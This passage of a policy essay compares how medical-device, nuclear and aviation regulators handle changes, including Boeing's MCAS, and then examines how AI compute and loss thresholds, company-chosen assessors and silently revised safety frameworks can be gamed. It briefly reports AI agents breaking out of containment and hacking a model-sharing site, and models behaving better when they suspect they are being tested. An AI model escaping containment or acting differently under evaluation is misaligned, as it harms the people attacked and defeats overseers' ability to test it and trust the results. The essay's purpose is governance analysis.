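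The result can depend on the written specification as much as on the danger. In two of the FDA's examples, a laboratory analyser mistakenly merges new records with old ones. If the programmers failed to follow a correct specification, fixing the code restores the cleared design and the manufacturer only files a note. If the specification itself was badly worded, the manufacturer has to rewrite it and work through the remaining questions. A language model rarely has a specification precise enough to make this distinction. After developers retrain a model to stop one kind of wrong answer, they can't easily show that they have restored an earlier design and changed nothing else.

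Software faults are systematic, meaning that they produce the same failure whenever the right conditions occur, so the statistics engineers use to estimate how often worn parts fail at random don't apply. Where nobody can estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA tells manufacturers to judge the risk by severity alone. This resembles the literal reading of Rule 11, under which a remote chance of death counts as much as a likely one, but the FDA's approach affects only whether it reviews the change and doesn't move the device to a higher class.

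Improvements can trigger a review too. A manufacturer that changes its software to make it significantly safer will probably need a new 510(k), because a significant effect on safety counts whether it is positive or negative. The FDA has reason to review such changes, since a new safeguard can fail or interfere with an old one. But patients keep the less safe version while the manufacturer waits for clearance. Schnurr raised a related worry about European law, where a broad reading of "affected" could discourage companies from fixing a bias.

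### From professional to home use

The hospital's launch is mainly a change of users, which the FDA treats as a labelling matter. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a companion guide for non-software changes, comes close to a fixed rule for one such change. A manufacturer that moves a device from prescription to over-the-counter use will probably need a new 510(k), because lay people may need very different instructions than professionals do. A move from over-the-counter to prescription use probably doesn't require one.

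Other changes of user or setting get a risk assessment. Moving a device from an operating suite to a recovery room may make little difference, since professionals supervise both. Moving it from professional to home use is more likely to need a new 510(k), because home users have less training and supervision, and the device may also be exposed to more dirt, knocks and electrical interference.

If the hospital's assistant were a cleared device, its manufacturer would therefore almost certainly need new FDA clearance before selling it to patients. Unlike Rule 11, the FDA's approach takes into account that a clinician is no longer involved. But the guide is for manufacturers, and a hospital could give patients access to a tool without anyone changing its label. This gap is bigger for AI than for most equipment, because a hospital can open a chat assistant to a hundred thousand people by changing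 a setting.

The manufacturer compares the changed device with the version that the FDA last cleared, even if it has made other changes since. Under this approach, the recruitment vendor with five small updates would compare its product after the fifth update with the original and find the whole five-point drop. When several changes happen together, the manufacturer assesses each one separately and then all of them combined.

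### Approving a set of changes in advance

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* points out that the FDA evaluates a device at one moment and expects it to stay largely the same. But developers of AI devices want to retrain them regularly. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make certain later changes without a new submission.

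The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes each planned change, sets out how it will develop and test the change, including the results the new version must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes, each linked to its own test, so a promise to "update the model from time to time" would be too vague.

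*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update to Fibresolve under such a plan. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers had to show that the retrained version met the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). They tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training. They also checked that it did not perform meaningfully worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

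Overall accuracy can't fall below the original targets, however many times the developers retrain the software. But if each new version only has to match its predecessor within, say, three percentage points in each subgroup, five updates could lower one subgroup's sensitivity by up to 15 points even though each update passes. A plan can prevent this by using the original version as the baseline for both comparisons.

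If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA generally considers the device adulterated and misbranded, and the agency can go to court to seize the device or stop its sale. The manufacturer therefore can't release a retrained model that misses its target and explain later.

However, a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its approved indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. The FDA thinks most changes to these would be too difficult to assess in advance. The manufacturer of the hospital's device could get advance approval for monthly retraining on new dosing data, but probably not for launching it to patients later. These plans best suit changes to the model, and most changes in the hospital's deployment conditions would still need a separate assessment.

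Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They identified 794, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA approved the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023 but didn't finalise its guidance until December 2024. Use may well grow now that manufacturers have final guidance, which they lacked for most of the period studied.

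About 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol for making them, a way to notify users and an assessment of their impact. The researchers used FDA databases, so an element missing from the public record may still have been in the manufacturer's submission. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect that there are unidentified barriers. The work involved may be one, because a manufacturer has to design tests for a change it may never make. If it expects only one or two updates, it may find separate submissions cheaper.

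### Eight criteria for a nuclear plant

American nuclear plants have worked under a change rule since 1962. The current version, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), lets an operator change its plant or procedures without the NRC's prior approval if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in its licence and meets none of eight criteria. The operator applies these criteria by comparing the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents the operator has analysed.

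The table groups the criteria and gives rough equivalents from the hospital.

| The operator needs approval if | What it might mean at the hospital |
|---|---|
| A known accident or equipment malfunction becomes more than minimally likelier (two criteria) | Sixteen times as many dose errors get past the reader |
| The consequences of a known accident or malfunction grow more than minimally (two criteria) | The assistant starts advising on insulin, so a wrong dose does more harm |
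| An accident of a different type becomes possible | A patient in crisis relies on the assistant |
| A malfunction with a different result becomes possible | A server failure that used to delay a clinician now leaves a patient without advice |
| A design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material is exceeded or altered | The hospital raises its own ceiling on high-risk dose errors |
| The operator departs from the method of analysis in its safety report | The hospital switches to an easier test of dose advice |

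The criteria cover changes in degree and changes in kind separately, unlike a one-tier increase or the AI Act's test for a substantial modification. They also make it harder for an operator to get a more favorable result by changing the calculation. The operator can replace a method only if the NRC has approved the new one for that purpose, and can adjust part of a method only if the results stay conservative or essentially the same.

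The rule doesn't define "more than a minimal increase". Before 1999, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read literally, this covered any increase. The NRC (1999) removed this test, known as the "unreviewed safety question", and began to allow minimal increases. Guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, gives some numerical limits. For example, an operator that calculates the likelihood of a malfunction needs approval if a change more than doubles it.

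For radiation doses, the NRC allows an increase of up to 10% of the gap between the dose that the operator currently predicts and the regulatory limit. Suppose the limit is 25 units and the prediction is 5. The gap is 20, so a change may add 2. The next may add only 1.8, because the gap has shrunk to 18. After n changes of the largest permitted size, the predicted dose is:

dose = 25 − 20 × 0.9^n

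The prediction never quite reaches the limit, but after seven changes it is about 15.4, and the operator has used more than half of the original margin without prior approval. The operator has to stop sooner if the NRC's review plan sets a lower guideline for that accident.

The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards found that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification, even though the agency's staff and the industry agreed on it, and asked for a fuller discussion of incremental changes. The figure was a compromise that made the rule easier to apply, much like the tiers in a blanket escalation rule.

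The NRC proposed further changes in July 2026. Under the proposal, operators could use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). They could also change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking them. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the wider package would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Engineers could use risk results to settle many disputes about pumps and valves, whose failure rates they have recorded for decades, but such results are much less helpful when the change involves software.

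### Why digital controls are hard to judge

Many US plants still use analogue controls that are ageing and difficult to replace. Suppose a plant has two pumps that supply water for making steam, each with its own analogue controller, and wants to install digital ones. All the figures in this example are invented. Each old controller fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the other, so both fail together once in a million:

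10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6

Each digital controller is ten times as reliable and fails once in 10,000 demands. But both run the same software, and 5% of failures come from a fault that affects both at once. The chance of losing both pumps is now about:

0.05 × 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-6

The upgrade has made each controller ten times as reliable but the loss of both pumps five times as likely. An engineer who assesses only one controller would see just the improvement. Engineers call the failure of both controllers from a single cause a common-cause failure. The estimated risk of losing both pumps depends almost entirely on the 5% figure, which nobody can measure well for software.

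The NRC responded in 2018 with guidance that lets operators argue qualitatively that the likelihood of a shared software failure is "sufficiently low". It must be much lower than the likelihood of the single failures in the safety report, and comparable to that of other shared failures the report leaves out, such as maintenance errors. Operators can't use this argument to replace a reactor's main protection systems. For everything else, the decision depends on engineers' judgement about the quality of the design, testing and operating history.

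The criteria on new kinds of failure are also hard to apply. If one software fault disables both pumps, the failure is new at the level of the controllers, since the old ones couldn't fail that way. It may not be new at the level of the whole plant, if the safety report already analyses a total loss of feedwater. Operators and NRC staff disagreed over which level to use. In 2020 the NRC endorsed, with clarifications, an industry guide that compares effects at the level of the plant's safety analysis. The same guide's general rules limit "accidents of a different type" to those about as likely as the ones already in the report, so an operator doesn't need approval for every imaginable accident.

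The FDA is blunter about the same kind of upgrade. It says that replacing analogue with digital control in a medical device almost always needs a new 510(k), because the change usually happens as part of a major redesign. This rule is easier to predict and probably catches more shared software faults. It would also be more expensive at a nuclear plant, where an operator that postpones an upgrade has to keep running equipment it can no longer buy spare parts for.

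Common-cause failure applies to AI too. If a hospital uses one copy of a model to write dose advice and another copy to check it, both may miss the same drug interaction. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. If they always missed the same errors, they would together miss 10%, the same as one check alone.

The rest of the nuclear method is harder to transfer. Its criteria refer to accidents "previously evaluated" in a plant's safety report, which can run to thousands of pages. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell which tools and guardrails it covered. An AI developer that hasn't recorded the types of accident it considered can't say whether another accident is of a different type. The rule's long use also doesn't show how often operators' judgements are right. The NRC (1997) reported that inspections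 had found better evaluations after operators adopted shared guidance, but that finding doesn't measure how many accidents the evaluations prevented.

### The changed product rule for aircraft

Aviation regulators face a different problem because safety standards improve while manufacturers continue to sell versions of old designs. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and the 737 MAX in 2017. Under the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, a manufacturer must normally show that a changed aircraft meets the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change.

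Older standards can still apply if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it doesn't affect the part of the aircraft in question, or that meeting the new standard would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it does not retain the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the aircraft's certification. The FAA must also consider the change together with earlier relevant design changes. If a redesign is so extensive that almost everything needs a new investigation, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate, the approval for a whole design.

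The test about assumptions would suit AI systems well. At the hospital, the launch makes the assumption "a clinician reads every draft" false, and that alone would make the change significant, without anyone estimating an error rate. But the test works only if someone has written the assumption down and notices when it stops being true, which Boeing and the FAA didn't manage with the 737 MAX.

### How MCAS grew

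The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit further forward. At steep nose-up angles the engine housings produce extra lift, which makes the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only if the aircraft had both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that it also needed MCAS at low speed, close to a stall. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. An aircraft near a low-speed stall doesn't experience high g-forces, so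 Boeing removed that condition, and MCAS could then activate on the reading of a single angle-of-attack sensor. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot had corrected the last movement.

The extended MCAS was a change in both degree and kind. It moved the stabilizer further, and one faulty sensor could now trigger it during an ordinary climb after take-off.

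Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight, and it kept that rating. FAA guidance limits how often a failure may occur according to its severity. A major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than about once in a billion and must never result from a single fault. Boeing could therefore accept a single sensor, and a failure rate about 10,000 times higher than a catastrophic rating would have allowed.

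The rating depended on how pilots would respond. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser. Boeing had not simulated the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, or the several cockpit warnings that the same fault would set off. The pilots therefore had a simpler problem in the tests than they would have had in flight. Like the hospital that had never measured how often its clinicians caught errors, Boeing relied on people to catch an error in conditions it had not tested.

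Pilots were usually assumed to respond to an unwanted activation in about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

### What the investigations found

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. Together the accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

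In October 2019, Indonesia's transport safety committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash and listed nine contributing factors. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond were consistent with industry guidelines but proved wrong. These assumptions, and an incomplete review of what else would happen in the cockpit, made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable. The committee also found failures outside Boeing, including a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated by about 21 degrees.

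The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reviewed the certification process and found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted. Information about MCAS was spread across many documents, and the FAA knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel recommended revising the changed product rule so that regulators assess every change at the level of the whole aircraft.

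The US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020) reported that Boeing gave the FAA no certification documents that described the extension in detail. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not. According to the House committee, participants at a 2013 Boeing meeting recommended describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. In 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS.

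Ethiopia's final report concentrated on MCAS, and American and French investigators objected that it included too little about the crew's actions. This disagreement may matter little for judging the hazard assessment, because if a safety rating depends on pilots responding correctly within seconds, crews who struggle to do so are evidence against the rating.

Boeing's extension of MCAS was an important change during the MAX's development, but it didn't lead to a full reassessment of the hazard with the right people involved. That failure was more direct than any in the changed product rule, which determined the standards that applied to the MAX as a new version of the 737. The FAA was still certifying the aircraft when Boeing extended MCAS, so no approved product had changed, and nobody needed to apply for permission to change one.

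The months between the crashes bear on the choice of a temporary step-up. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the problem, and Boeing began to redesign the software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying, and the second crash came little more than four months after the first. The interim measure relied on pilots' responses, which were also the weak point in the original analysis. Grounding the fleet until the redesign was ready would have been stricter but expensive, and regulators did it anyway after the second crash.

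The FAA allowed the MAX to fly passengers again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and moves the stabiliser only as far as pilots can counteract with the control column. Congress also required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and told the FAA to re-examine the changed product rule.

One disaster can't show how well the rule usually works, because thousands of aircraft changes never cause an accident and are never investigated. MCAS was far simpler than a language model. Engineers could say exactly what it would do for any combination of inputs, yet the analysis still failed, mainly because of what they assumed about people and how they divided up the information. An AI developer has the same problems and also can't predict the software's behaviour. New tools or settings could therefore create hazards nobody has listed,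 a concern at least as serious for AI as for aircraft.

### Who decides, and what counts as the starting point

The three regimes have much in common, but they differ in who makes the first decision and how they treat a series of small changes.

| | Medical devices (510(k)) | Nuclear plants (50.59) | Aircraft (21.101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a change needs more review | The manufacturer | The plant's operator | The FAA, from the manufacturer's proposal |
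| What the company records | The change and its reasons, in its own files | A written evaluation against the eight criteria | Evidence that the changed design meets the applicable standards |
| Who else sees a "no" | FDA inspectors, if they ask | The NRC, in a summary at least every 24 months | FAA staff, or company staff acting for the FAA |
| Starting point for the comparison | The version the FDA last cleared | The safety report, including all later changes | Current standards, with earlier design changes in view |

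The nuclear starting point moves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, operators treat the safety report as already including the changes they have made since its last update. Suppose the hospital accepts 5 dose errors per 100,000 answers, and three successive changes each raise the number by half, to 7.5, 11.3 and 16.9. If a rule required approval whenever a change more than doubled the errors, a hospital with a moving starting point would never need it, even though the errors have more than tripled. A hospital that compared each version with the last one reviewed from outside would need approval at the second change. (The doubling threshold is borrowed from nuclear guidance, and the FDA has no such number.)

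A baseline that moves with each change is still useful, because an engineer planning the next change needs to know how the plant works today. A company can compare a new version with both the current one and an older one. For an AI system with automated tests, the second comparison should take little more work than running the older version again.

A bigger difficulty is that outside review can come late. A nuclear operator that wrongly decides it needs no approval for a change may not have to send the NRC a summary for up to two years, and a device manufacturer's mistake can stay in its files until an inspector asks for them. That delay may be tolerable for a pump that will run for decades, but an AI developer that reported its changes every 24 months would often be describing models it had already replaced.

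## Which approach is easier to game?

Under either approach, companies can lower a safety requirement without lowering the risk. How easy a fixed rule is to game depends mostly on its trigger. The hospital can hardly hide that patients are using its assistant, but it may be able to keep a reported number just below a limit. Reassessment is probably easier to game when the company runs it, because the company then influences who does the assessment, what it covers and what counts as passing. Outsiders also struggle to tell a generous judgement from an honest one.

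### Getting round a fixed rule

If 12,000 patients want the service, the hospital could avoid the rule that requires an on-call pharmacist above 10,000 patient users. It could close registration at 9,999, or run two services with 6,000 patients each on the same model. It could also close registration at 9,999 and encourage the registered patients to ask twice as many questions, which the rule doesn't count. Closing registration alone at least spares 2,001 people any wrong advice. Splitting the service leaves the risk to patients unchanged, and doubling the questions doubles the errors.

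Economists can detect whether organisations are staying below a cut-off to avoid a rule by counting how many sit just below it. If nobody is avoiding the rule, the number of organisations should change smoothly across the cut-off. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, and unusually many firms stop just short of that size. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this bunching to estimate what the laws cost.

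Nobody appears to have run the same test on AI models, and there may be too few models for it to work. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 training operations in April 2025, and only two above 10^26. With so few models, and estimates instead of reported figures, a cluster just under a threshold could easily be chance.

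Splitting can work on AI models too. Suppose a company modifies someone else's model in two rounds, each using 20% of the original training compute. Each round stays below the EU's one-third threshold, but together they come to 40%, so whether the company becomes the provider depends on whether the regulator adds them up.

### Training compute as a trigger

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government about models above 10^26 operations and report their security measures and test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, uses the same 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model.

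*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the best-known defence of these thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler also consider compute fairly hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods will generally get a weaker model, which should also be less dangerous.

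One proposal uses a compute threshold only to decide which models get a closer look. Because some high-compute models are harmless and some low-compute models are harmful, the tests that follow should determine the safeguards. A regulator could still require precautionary safeguards at the threshold as a temporary step-up, provided it can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Using the threshold to trigger tests should also reduce the temptation to cheat, since a company has less reason to avoid testing than to avoid expensive controls.

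A harder problem is deciding which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. But they cited estimates that improvements made after that run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those estimates, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 and still fall below the EU's threshold.

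Under the preamble to the AI Act, a model's training compute includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Otherwise a company could use a large model to write the training data for a smaller one and report only the compute used to train the smaller model.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several countries assumed that larger training runs were the way to make AI more capable, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before answering. Caputo was right about the new methods, but the paper also suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which OpenAI's figures for 2026 contradict.

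### Avoidance or an outdated proxy?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic later clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

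A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not count as a frontier model under SB 53, even if it was among the most capable in the world. Anthropic could still have duties under the law because of its larger models, and it publishes safety reports anyway. But a regulator that relied on this threshold would have missed several models worth examining.

This looks much more like a proxy going out of date than like avoidance. Training a model with less compute saves money whether or not a law sets a compute threshold. The LessWrong discussion also quotes Anthropic as writing that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. A company trying to stay under a limit would more likely stop just below it, because using even less compute would reduce the model's capability for no legal benefit. The threshold could still have had some influence on Anthropic's decisions.

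*Efficiency alone can make a threshold obsolete quite quickly.* *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the improvement in training methods at about sixfold a year. If a given level of ability needs C₀ operations today, then after t years it needs:

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

An ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. The number of operations would fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold after roughly 15 months, even if no one were trying to avoid the threshold.

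The threshold can also become too strict. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and many of them will presumably be well behind the frontier by then. Heim and Koessler cite better methods as a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that the models above it pose little risk as a reason to raise it.

One alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Companies would have no fixed number to stay under, but the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. Kaplan reports that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. If the regulator relied on an outside estimate of 5 × 10^26 when the largest run was really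 10^26, the cut-off would be 5 × 10^25 instead of 10^25, and models between the two would not be covered.

Regulators need to know whether a threshold is outdated or companies are deliberately avoiding it, because the remedies differ. They can fix an outdated threshold by revising it, and a company that follows the rule honestly has done nothing wrong. If companies are deliberately staying below the threshold, lowering it may just give them a new number to stay below, so regulators have to change what they count.

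Fixed definitions can also miss an event that nobody could have tailored to them. After OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### A limit based on pretraining loss

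OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring what training achieves instead of how much compute it uses. In pretraining, the main first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then measure its loss on text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e^loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

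Pachocki (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026) proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

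Loss has an advantage over compute because loss falls when training methods improve. Pachocki adds that loss works no matter how much of the research AI has automated. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the older rate but about seven weeks at the newer one, which would leave little time for developers who waited until 0.70 to start work on better monitoring.

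Kaplan welcomed the proposal but listed three drawbacks. The most basic is that loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using a combined capability score. 杨, of the Chinese news site ifeng, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reported the results.

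| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same problem over a longer period. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress must have come from training after pretraining. A loss limit set just beyond GPT-4 could have allowed all of that progress.

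Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse, for example by adjusting how it trains, without weakening the finished model. This is the most serious of the three objections for gaming, because a developer that inflates its loss may give up almost no capability, while cutting compute normally sacrifices some.

A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a company could comply fully with the limit and end up with a more dangerous model than it would have built without it.

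Anthropic isn't a neutral critic of the limit, because a simple version would probably bind it first. Manheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 700, but one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, so a limit of 0.60 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Choosing the test text is harder, because OpenAI used its own private code and other companies can't run the same test.

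Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the list of drawbacks suggests. Pachocki never proposed using loss alone, and Kaplan wants to track loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

### Getting round a reassessment

A company facing a reassessment can game it by choosing a friendly assessor. The clearest evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The limit was a fixed number, but plants could appear to meet it without cutting emissions because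 they could influence the measurement.

AI companies often choose their outside reviewers too, or do the assessment themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the publication of one outside review. It didn't use that right, but such a term could make a reviewer cautious. No study appears to have measured whether reviewers chosen by AI companies are more lenient than others.

People can also game the description of the system. If the hospital's first assessment covers "use in healthcare settings", staff can argue that it already covers the launch to patients. A vendor might instead describe its product narrowly, as a drafting aid for clinicians, which keeps it in a lower class, while knowing that customers will give it to patients. Both descriptions could be honest. An assessor can catch a description that is too broad by asking for the evidence behind each use it covers, and one that is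 too narrow by checking how customers use the product.

Test results may mislead even an honest assessor if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Pachocki expects future models to be more aware of when they are being tested.

### Rewriting the standard

A company that writes its own safety framework can also change what counts as passing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often AI developers do this without telling readers. It collected every public version it could find of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. It traced 710 commitments, recorded whether each became stronger or weaker, and checked whether the developer's account of the revision mentioned the change.

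Eight of the twelve revisions came with such an account. Those eight contained 392 material changes, such as changes to a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it binds the company.

| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that something of this kind had changed | 134 | 34% |
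| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 252 silent changes (64%) combines the last two rows. Readers of the accounts would have had some warning of about half of these changes.

Across the twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Where developers published an account of their changes, they did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments or 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as research running at twice its 2020–2024 pace. The new version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", although the company described the thresholds as sharpened in its announcement. Changes like this make both approaches easier to game because they turn a fixed trigger into a matter of judgement.

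Weakening a commitment can be sensible. Anthropic loosened its early autonomy threshold because the safeguards were out of proportion to the danger, and Zhu's method would count a correction like that as a weakening. Zhu also draws no conclusion about intent, and the people who write a changelog may be keener to describe what they have added.

The counts depend on many close judgements. Zhu was the only human coder and worked with several Claude models, which are made by one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items. For changes that came with an account, they agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether the account mentioned the change at all, but only 76% of the time when they also had to distinguish full from partial announcements. The finding that many changes go unmentioned is therefore more reliable than the figure of 64%.

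### What makes gaming harder

Regulators can use several measures at once and scrutinize any company that exceeds one of them. Suppose each of three measures misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the three together miss only 2.7% of dangerous models but flag about 14% of harmless ones. In practice, measures often fail together. For example, neither pretraining compute nor pretraining loss captures reinforcement learning, so a company can avoid exceeding both by shifting its effort there.

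A better combination would include a measure of something the others don't cover. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with tests of ability or with the number of users. User numbers would reflect some changes in deployment conditions even when the model stays the same, but nobody knows them before launch. Kaplan's proposed measure of how much AI speeds up research would fill another gap, but Anthropic and METR have found it hard to say whether that figure is above or below two.

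Counting changes cumulatively deals with splitting. A regulator can use the last externally reviewed version as the baseline, as the FDA does, or add up all the changes a company has made to a model over a year. The hospital's two services would count as one because they use the same model for the same purpose. A company could still try to restart the count by renaming an old system, so the rule would have to define when a product counts as new.

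Outside access is the main protection against a friendly assessor. California's law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies powers to check what the companies report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as combining flexibility with independent accountability. Access alone may not be enough if the company still picks and pays the reviewer. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

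Randomly assigning reviewers would be harder in AI because few people are qualified and many of them know one another. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Paying reviewers from a common fund looks more practical because it doesn't require more experts.

Publishing the reasons for a change is the easiest remedy, but it is a weak one if a company can keep those reasons general. California already requires large developers to justify a material change to their framework within 30 days. Zhu found no fall in silent changes after the requirement took effect in January 2026, though eight revisions are too few to measure its effect. Longer explanations didn't seem to help much either.

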